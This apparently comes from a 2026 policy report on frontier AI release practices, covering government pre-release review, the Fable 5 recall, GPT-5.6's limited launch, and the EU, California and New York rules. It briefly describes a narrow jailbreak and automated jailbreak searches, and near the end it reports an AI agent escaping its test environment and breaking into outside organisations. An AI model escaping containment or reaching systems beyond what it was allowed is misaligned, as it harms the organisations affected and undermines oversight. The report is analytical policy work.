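Keeping the problem secret had also not led to a fix the first time. A PHP developer noticed one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody found a practical way to exploit it, and the team could not agree on a repair. One option would have broken existing programs, and another would have required changes to thousands of extensions. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision process and lack of resources. In 2026, after seeing a working attack, the team finished a repair in 55 days. It touched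 390 files, so the team could hardly have written it overnight, even in an emergency.

Publishing a fix starts another race, in which attackers try to exploit the flaw before users update. Arghire reports that mass activity began soon after the patches came out, and that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Firefox's developers publish changes to their code before users receive the update. Epoch AI showed in October that an open model, GLM-5.3, could turn such changes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. These attacks needed only one click from the victim.

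### How developers could lengthen the window

Developers could agree to hold back comparable models for the same period. Several companies followed OpenAI's schedule for GPT-2, which is some evidence that this works among companies, though two students did not follow it. Several organisations kept the PHP secret for 54 days, long enough to write a fix, before it came out in several places on one day. Daubois blames people who "chose not to wait". Such an agreement is therefore more useful for weeks than for years. Competitors who fix release dates together also risk breaking competition law.

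OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their most permissive security models in April 2026. This probably lengthened the window for people who could not get around the safeguards on GPT-5.5. But each company had its own reasons to be careful, so their similar choices are not good evidence that they coordinated.

Moonshot has a rule that its models must be less capable than closed models that have been public for three months. This rule could be the basis for an agreement that includes open developers, because a closed developer that held back a model for longer would also delay the open equivalent. Moonshot would have to let outsiders check how its models compare with the closed ones, and other open developers would have to accept the same limit.

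Judging by K3.1 Pro, removing dangerous skills gives institutions less time. Without the removal, Moonshot's score on its hacking test would have risen by 57.2 points in the 99 days between the launches of K3 and K3.1 Pro. If progress had been steady, the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed would equal about 16 days of progress. The true delay could be longer, since the last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain. It could also be shorter, because anyone with the weights can train the model on security material again.

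A developer can also open an API first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with K3 and K3.1 Pro. K3 became available on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as still to come, so the two institutes could warn people about the model's hacking ability before anyone could download it. For K3.1 Pro, the weights came 12 days after the API.

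This delays only the uses that the provider would have blocked or noticed, and the point after which nobody can withdraw the model. It gives institutions no more time to respond to uses the API already allows. Z.AI's release order for GLM-5.3 was better in this respect, because vetted partners tested the model before the API opened.

Eleven or twelve days is enough for an institute that has its tests ready. AISI took six days to publish its first results on Mythos Preview. But open-source maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by that model, and ENISA spent more than three months just negotiating access. Moonshot could wait longer before publishing weights and earn money from the API in the meantime.

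## Government review before release

In most of the releases described so far, the developer decided who got a model and when. In June 2026, the US government began to make some of those decisions. It announced a voluntary review of new models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released, and asked OpenAI to release its next model to a small group first.

### The executive order of 2 June

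President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after turning down a stricter version. Under the signed order, the government asks developers for about a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in the earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had cancelled a May signing event, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China (San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*).

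Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to build, among other things, a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

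The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get access next.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though some accounts, such as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, describe them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. A developer could give the government 30 days and its partners another 60, and the public would then get the model 90 days after the government.

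The order covers fewer dangers than the term "frontier model" suggests, because the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. The order also doesn't distinguish between hosted models and open weights. If a developer intends to publish weights without a partner stage, it is unclear from the text when the 30-day period should begin.

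Under Section 3, the order also cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order itself. Just Security argues that to go further lawfully, the administration would have had to rely on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get a new one from Congress.

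Before the order, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had already announced on 5 May voluntary agreements with several leading developers for government access before release, according to EY. The order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models matter most. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a wider shift in federal policy, away from making AI systems behave as people intend and towards protecting them from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

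Section 2 of the order has had less attention, but it deals with the problem that slowed open-source maintainers after Mythos Preview. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to keep groups from scanning the same software, to check the flaws they find, and to set priorities for repairs. The section also required CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order does not name the Federal Reserve, which still lacked Mythos at the time.

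### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government intervened in two releases before the framework was ready.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | Commerce Department issues its directive; Anthropic takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for roughly 100 organisations; GPT-5.6 opens to about 20 |
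| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release |
| Early August | The administration finalises the framework but does not publish it |

The Commerce Department acted under export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Its directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Chat services rarely know a customer's citizenship, though they may know which country the customer is in.

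Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that Amazon had given the administration a description of one, and that the White House worried about Chinese access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so anyone who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards would in effect have Mythos.

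Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills.

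The company also objected to the standard, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak, so it tries to make successful attacks narrow or difficult and to catch them quickly.

The government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in downplaying the problem. Officials could reasonably worry more about a small flaw in a very capable model's safeguards than about the same flaw in a weaker model's. But if Anthropic's comparison was right, removing Fable 5 did little to keep this skill from attackers, who could still use GPT-5.5.

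Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls in this way. The legal basis is doubtful. Under the "deemed export" theory, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, but customers of a hosted model receive only its outputs, not its weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the Commerce Department's own export bureau has said potential access to something that does not yet exist is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created the category for model weights.

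Whatever its legal merits, the directive worked within hours because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have kept the copies they downloaded in those three days.

The withdrawal did not give institutions useful extra time to respond, because nobody had told banks or hospitals that they would get more time, or how much. Some defenders also lost a tool in the meantime. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. About 200 organisations had belonged to Project Glasswing, so many of them were probably still waiting for access, although they could use Anthropic's older models.

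### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the release while the administration built its framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

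On 26 June, OpenAI gave about 20 organisations access to the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company had told the government about its partners' participation. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners. These are different arrangements, because a company that only informs officials still makes the final choice. OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or kinds of organisation, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them maintain widely used software.

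Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. The company said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and people defending computer systems. OpenAI accepted the limits because it thought doing so was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

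The administration cleared that release by 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### What reviewers can do in 30 days

CAISI used the time before GPT-5.6's wide release for further testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI also used the preview to find out how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work, before millions of people encountered them. Outside testers kept looking for jailbreaks.

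These are sensible uses of 12 days, but they mostly teach the government and the developer about the model and do not fix flaws in a bank's software. The partners may have used GPT-5.6 to find and fix flaws in their own software, but OpenAI has not said who they were.

A 30-day review has about 21 working days, close to the minimum of 20 that the EU's code of practice sets for outside evaluators. That is enough time to measure many capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute published its first results on Mythos Preview in six days. Reviewers could also compare a new model with those already on sale to see whether withholding it would deny attackers any capabilities they don't already have.

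Finding weaknesses in a model's safeguards is harder. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. To match that in 30 days, a government tester would need about 970 A100s running continuously. OpenAI still expected people to find new jailbreaks, and it set up a process for fixing them quickly.

Fable 5 had a clean test result before launch, but the Commerce Department acted against it three days after release. Anthropic says the US government, the British institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total testing the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Either the testers had missed something important, or officials later applied a stricter standard than the one used in testing. In both cases, customers could not rely on the earlier review.

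Thirty days is also a short time to fix flaws, since many open-source projects need more than the usual 90 days. Agencies could begin by scanning the government's own systems, but Section 3 does not require them to tell other software makers what they find. The NSA both spies on foreign computer systems and protects American ones, so it may sometimes have reasons to keep a flaw secret.

Giving the government access first can delay other defenders. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If only the government had had access to Mythos Preview for the first 30 days after that announcement, partners such as Mozilla would have started two weeks after a comparable rival went on sale. Giving agencies and software makers access on the same day would avoid this delay, and the order's wording permits it because 30 days is a maximum.

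### What the administration has kept secret

The administration finalised the framework in early August, roughly on the order's schedule, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

Governments have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a published list of hacking exercises would help developers train for the test and might give attackers ideas. They have much less reason to withhold how long a review takes, who can take part, what happens if the government and a developer disagree, or how officials choose trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists notes that government agencies both assess models and choose partners through internal processes.

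*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, identifies three more gaps. It is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A limit on sharing could greatly affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which published the first independent tests of Mythos Preview. If the framework delayed the institute's access or stopped it from publishing, institutions in many countries would lose a source of evidence they can use without having the model.

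The secrecy can also affect company staff. A critic quoted in the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* pointed out that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so they may not know the rules that govern their work.

### A licensing system in practice

In his article, Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that it works like one although no law created it. He had made the argument at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. He argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the administration now set the standards for new models and decided who got them early and when companies could release them.

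On this view, the recall of Fable 5 made later requests hard to refuse. The government's request to limit GPT-5.6 carried no legal penalty, but OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after seeing the government force OpenAI's main rival to switch off its best products without such a penalty.

People with quite different politics support this description. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order set up an approval system that is voluntary in name only, as its author had predicted when Trump signed the order. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the series of interventions a "shadow AI policy" with no clear rules.

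The public evidence should be read with caution because it comes mostly from two cases in June, before the framework existed. Anthropic's case involved a specific security report, and OpenAI says it agreed to the other request. The best evidence would come from a developer that turned down a review or released a covered model against the government's wishes. If the developer faced no consequences, "voluntary" would be a fair description. Because the framework is secret, outsiders may not learn of such a case.

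For June 2026, though, "licensing in practice" seems about right, because two of the leading developers waited for the government's permission before selling a model to the public. But they did not get the protections that a normal licensing law offers, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal.

Critics disagree about whether to remove the system or make it official. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" and welcomed that it was voluntary. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order created most of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the recall the worst version of licensing, because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold.

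Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a model for a time and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to require public disclosure and give the courts a role. He warns that without such limits, an administration could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a model before an election and leave out the other. He has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders currently have no way to check.

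Licensing the publication of weights would also raise a free-speech problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

A public process would also help the institutions that this kind of delay is supposed to protect. A hospital could plan around a review with known start and end dates, which it cannot do when a model becomes unavailable on a Friday evening and returns 19 days later.

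### Who gains and who loses

Security agencies gain the most from early access. They can test a model before criminals have it, warn the operators of important systems and start protecting the government's own networks. In April, by contrast, the Fed had to warn banks about a model it could not use. The benefit to everyone else depends on how quickly the agencies share what they learn.

Ordinary defenders go without better tools while a review lasts. The harm was modest for GPT-5.6, because 12 days is short compared with the months that many organisations take to repair a flaw. It would be greater if reviews regularly ran for the full 30 days and a long partner stage followed. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. A 12-day delay is only a small part of the roughly four-month lead that closed models have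 over open-weight ones. The recall may help those rivals more, because a customer abroad who has lost a hosted model overnight has good reason to prefer weights that nobody can withdraw.

Foreign governments have the weakest position. The directive of 12 June excluded all foreign nationals, so it treated a British official and a German bank the same as a hostile intelligence service. The European Commission had confirmed an agreement on access to Mythos 11 days earlier, and the directive interrupted talks about how ENISA would use the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* examines the consequences for countries such as India that depend on American models.

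These governments can still get warnings and test results from allies, but they have no vote on the threshold, no right to be trusted partners and no obvious way to appeal. A foreign agency that wants reliable early access therefore has to negotiate with the US government as well as the developer.

### Company promises in September

The next public step, a voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September, put more of the responsibility on the companies. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Trump also signed an executive order that day, but its purpose was to make "Super Intelligence"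 the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

Internal audits may prevent some bad releases, but they do not give regulators or schools earlier notice of a new capability unless the company shares its findings.

### Notice without a release: the December cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave notice of a danger without releasing a model. They said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but said there was no immediate threat to the public.

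Public warnings had begun three days earlier, when the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for these methods. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

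In the Mythos case, ENISA and the Fed wanted the model itself because they had to find unknown flaws in particular programs. Here, the main remedy already exists as a published standard. A bank can list where it uses older cryptography and start replacing it without seeing the model or the mathematics. Withholding the methods therefore harms a bank less than withholding Mythos did, and publishing them would help attackers at once.

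Without knowing which algorithms are weak, a bank cannot tell which of its systems to replace first and may spend months on one that was never at risk. Independent cryptographers cannot check the companies' assurance that the danger is not immediate. Britain got enough information to confirm the finding, but its briefing came from the US government, which here too had a large say in which foreign institutions learned more than the public.

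The executive order did not clearly require any of this. Section 3 covers access to models and does not call for developers to report discoveries they make with them. Anthropic and OpenAI could have told the government under a separate agreement or because the finding was serious.

The companies' plans give an idea of how long a response takes. Both have brought forward their switch to the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027, up to 207 days after the announcement. They have skilled engineers and know exactly what the weaknesses are. Hospitals and small banks will probably need longer, and another laboratory could find the same weaknesses before they finish.

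## Should the law treat release types as separate categories?

The US executive order of June 2026 provides for a review of any model that is good enough at hacking, whoever the developer plans to give it to. The binding laws in the EU, California and New York also depend more on the model than on how it is released. They use release mainly to set when a developer's duties begin. This works adequately for a model that goes straight on sale, but less well for one that never leaves the company or one whose weights the developer releases after starting to sell it.

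### What the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act treats a model separately from the system around it, such as a chat app. Its most relevant rules here cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

EU law treats most ways of releasing a model as the same event, called placing it on the market. This means supplying the model in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include an API, a public repository, a copy on a customer's own machines, a web chatbot and a mobile app.

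The Act also applies when a company puts a system into service, which can include supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. This second trigger covers systems but not models, which matters for models that only staff use.

The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones and could cause serious harm on a large scale. These developers have to assess and reduce the risks. Basdevant and colleagues note that the Act identifies such models partly by the computing used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

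Article 53 of the EU AI Act partly exempts developers of open-source models. They need not write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, as the Brussels think tank CEPS explains in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). Open release thus reduces developers' duties for less capable models but not for the most capable ones.

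Two further exemptions protect research. Article 2 of the Act, as amended in 2026, excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must give the Commission access to a model for evaluation (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

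### What "deploy" means in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This definition covers partner access, APIs, chat interfaces and open weights alike, but not giving the model to someone mainly to help develop or evaluate it.

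The developer must publish a transparency report on a new model's intended uses and restrictions by the time it deploys the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

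SB 53 also has rules for internal use. Large developers must explain in a published framework how they review the risks before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state government can therefore learn about a model's risks before anyone outside the company has used it. But the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a bank or hospital won't learn about the risks from them unless an official passes the information on.

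New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The March amendment aligned some key definitions with California's, probably including "deploy". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's incident reports must also state whether the incident involved internal use.

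The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's law applies to companies that develop, deploy or operate a model in the state, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write further rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it could in principle use a developer's report to warn them quite quickly.

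### Three ways to design the duties

Legislators could set duties by capability alone. France's 2022 proposal for the AI Act was similar, in that its definition did not depend on how a provider brought a system to market. A developer cannot escape such duties by choosing a different release type. But the duties have to suit every release type, so they tend to be general, such as assessing and reducing risks. An order to recall a model, for example, works for a chat app but not for a file that people have already copied.

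Lawmakers could instead give each release mode its own duties, regardless of what the model can do. A developer would then know its duties without waiting for test results. But a student who published the weights of a small translation model would face the same rules as Moonshot would for Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI argued in its 2024 comment on open weights that assessing catastrophic risks could take up a substantial part of the budget for a small training run, and that regulators should not expect these assessments for models trained on that scale.

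A mixed design would use a model's capability to determine whether duties apply and its release mode to determine which ones. OpenAI's comment comes close to proposing this. OpenAI wanted developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more to assess catastrophic risks before any kind of release. For open weights, it wanted the tests to also cover ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

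OpenAI was selling access to hosted models at the time, so extra tests for open weights would mostly have burdened its competitors. But it has since published open-weight models of its own. The reason for the extra tests, that people can remove safeguards from weights they hold, is also sound regardless of who proposes them.

California's law already combines the two criteria in a simple way, using computing power to determine whether it applies and setting different duties for internal use and deployment. It does not distinguish between giving a model to 12 companies and publishing it for everyone.

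### The argument for separate categories

The case for separate categories depends on three claims:

- Release modes differ in how many people they reach, whether the developer can reverse them, and how much notice they give institutions.
- These differences change the risk.
- Regulators can tell the modes apart.

Release types differ in whether the developer can withdraw a model and in how many people it reaches. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, while Meta could not retrieve LLaMA, and ChatGPT reached far more people than Mythos Preview. These differences support treating release types as separate legal categories. But an open API is nearly public, so the law should not put APIs in one category and chat apps in another. It would be more useful to separate models whose users need the provider's approval from models whose users do not.

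It is harder to show that release mode by itself changes the risk. Basdevant and colleagues warn that focusing too much on weights or release strategy may lead people to overlook what shapes a system's risks in practice. Safety also depends on where and how someone uses a model, and the system around an open model can include safeguards that the model lacks. An open model that summarises letters on a clinic's own computer may well be safer than a hosted agent that can make payments.

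How a model is released seems to matter mostly when the model can do something dangerous. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, which can't be undone, and found almost no misuse. Publishing the weights of a model like Mythos Preview would be much more serious. This is a good reason for the law to treat release types as separate categories, but only for models above some level of capability.

Regulators can usually see whether a developer offers a model as a download, through a public app or by application only. They have more trouble seeing who uses it, because customers build public products on restricted APIs. If a provider has 300 approved customers and each has a 1% chance of launching an app that passes any request to the model, the chance that at least one does so is about 95%. A restricted API with many customers is therefore likely to become open to the public through at least one of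 them, and the regulator may not know which one.

A law could classify each release by the access its least restricted user has. It would also need a rule for accidents such as the LLaMA leak, which changed the release mode without any decision by Meta.

### Choosing the lightest category

Even if all three claims hold, developers will adjust their behavior to fit the categories. A company that has few duties while only its staff use a model has a reason to keep the model internal for longer. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. A developer in California might also describe its early customers as evaluators, since giving them a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment there.

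Choosing a release type because it carries the lightest duties is a problem only when that type is not the safest. If the duties on open weights led a developer to stay with an API for three more months, institutions would gain time to respond, which is partly what the categories are for. Staff-only use should not carry the lightest duties by default, even though it looks safest, because it often involves a company's most capable models, with broad permissions and no outside users to notice a fault.

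Approval schemes can also favour established companies. CEPS observes that early access to Mythos went to Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which were "already large enough to be in the room". If the law required a partner stage for every dangerous model, such companies could regularly get a head start on improving their products as well as their security. Large developers can also afford the lawyers and testers that approval requires. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed new legislation, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

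The objection is stronger against a licence that an official can refuse than against a duty to give notice, which costs a small company little. It would also help to publish the criteria for choosing partners and to include public bodies and small software projects among them. SB 53 protects small developers by limiting its heaviest duties to companies with high revenue, although a small developer could still build something dangerous.

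### Models that only staff use

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, examines whether the AI Act covers internal use. The argument against coverage is that duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places them on the market, and a model used only by staff has not been placed there. *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory notes that introduce the Act, also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market.

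Pistillo's main counter-argument depends on the difference between models and systems. An internal model usually needs an interface, tools and access to company data to be useful, and these make it part of a system. When a company puts such a system into service for its own use, Recital 97 treats the model inside it as placed on the market. On this reading, the Act covers a good deal of internal use in the EU.

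The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses a similar test. Writing code for a company's next chatbot would probably be essential to a product, but planning the office canteen's menu would not.

A company could still argue that its internal model is exempt as scientific research. Pistillo replies that this exemption applies only if science is the model's sole purpose. The Act has a separate exclusion for product-oriented research, which lasts only until the system goes on the market or into service, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute.

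Pistillo separates scientific research from product research by borrowing from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions on less than one tonne of a substance a year. The equivalent in AI might be training a small model to display a particular fault so that researchers can study it. Using a powerful model to speed up the development of its commercial successor would count as product research. The comparison is helpful but not binding, and a court could prefer a broader definition. EU data protection law, for example, treats privately funded research and technological development as scientific.

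The dispute became practical in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Soares reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described an EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

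*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The same sources think the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

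The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This is fairly convincing for a model that the company later sells, but less so for a prototype that never leaves the laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out to Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. If the Act applies only to models that are sold, nobody may know whether it covered an incident until the company decides whether to sell the model.

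The research exemption excludes real-world testing, but this exclusion is of limited help to the Commission. Article 3 defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it complies with the Act. A company whose agent escapes from a simulation has affected the real world without setting out to run such a test.

An explicit category for staff-only use would settle much of this, and California has shown that legislators can write one. But California's incident-reporting rules are narrow. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that broke into another company's systems and injured nobody might not count, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

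OpenAI has adopted its own stages. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. This policy treats the start of staff use as a kind of release, which seems right. The company also now prepares safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for the next step. But OpenAI can change its own rules, and outsiders take part in the decision only if it invites them.

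In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The delay would restrict what a model is used for rather than who can use it, so a law based only on who has access would not cover it.

A wait of 60 days is about twice the EU code's minimum for outside evaluators. It could give testers a realistic chance to find problems before the model influences its successor. It would help banks and hospitals only if someone told them about the model's abilities during the wait. Amodei also wants outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Those inside evaluators could tell banks and hospitals what the model can do, if the law allowed it.

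### A programme for vetted partners

Project Glasswing's launch partners were all American. If they used Mythos Preview only in the United States, Anthropic may not have placed it on the EU market in April 2026. The June expansion, which reportedly included organisations in Germany and France, would then have been the first clear placement on that market. If a launch partner's European staff used the model, the first placement could have been earlier. Pistillo notes that the meaning of "on the Union market" is still unclear.

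A duty that begins with the first European customer comes too late for a model like Mythos. Software flaws in Germany were just as exposed even though the companies using Mythos were in California. A capability-based duty to notify regulators could begin when the developer's own tests show that a model has a dangerous skill, wherever the developer's partners are.

SB 53 would treat partner access as deployment, because the partners used the model to repair their own software rather than mainly to evaluate it. For a model above the computing threshold, the transparency report would therefore have been due by March, when the partners were already using it, rather than at the April announcement. Other institutions would have had some weeks more notice, but attackers would also have learned about the model earlier. A confidential report to regulators when partners get access, followed by a public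 one, would be a reasonable compromise.

Regulators also need to test the model. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate models' hacking abilities itself, citing ENISA's wait for Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said earlier in 2026 that access would become mandatory where necessary once the AI Office's powers took effect in August (Pisonero Hernández). Those powers belong to the Commission, so a bank supervisor would probably still have to ask the developer for access.

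With separate categories, the law could require any company running a partner programme to give regulators access, but this would also apply to a company testing a harmless writing assistant with ten customers. The mixed design avoids this problem. Any of the designs would leave a gap in Europe, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A programme limited to defence ministries could therefore fall outside it.

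### An API behind another company's chatbot

When a travel company builds a public chatbot on another developer's API, the AI Act divides responsibility between them. The developer has already placed the model on the market and keeps the duties that come with doing so. The travel company is a downstream provider, responsible for the system it built. According to the Commission's FAQ, companies that modify a model take over the provider's duties only in exceptional cases. Under California's SB 53, the developer has deployed the model, and the travel company usually has no duties because it has not trained a frontier model.

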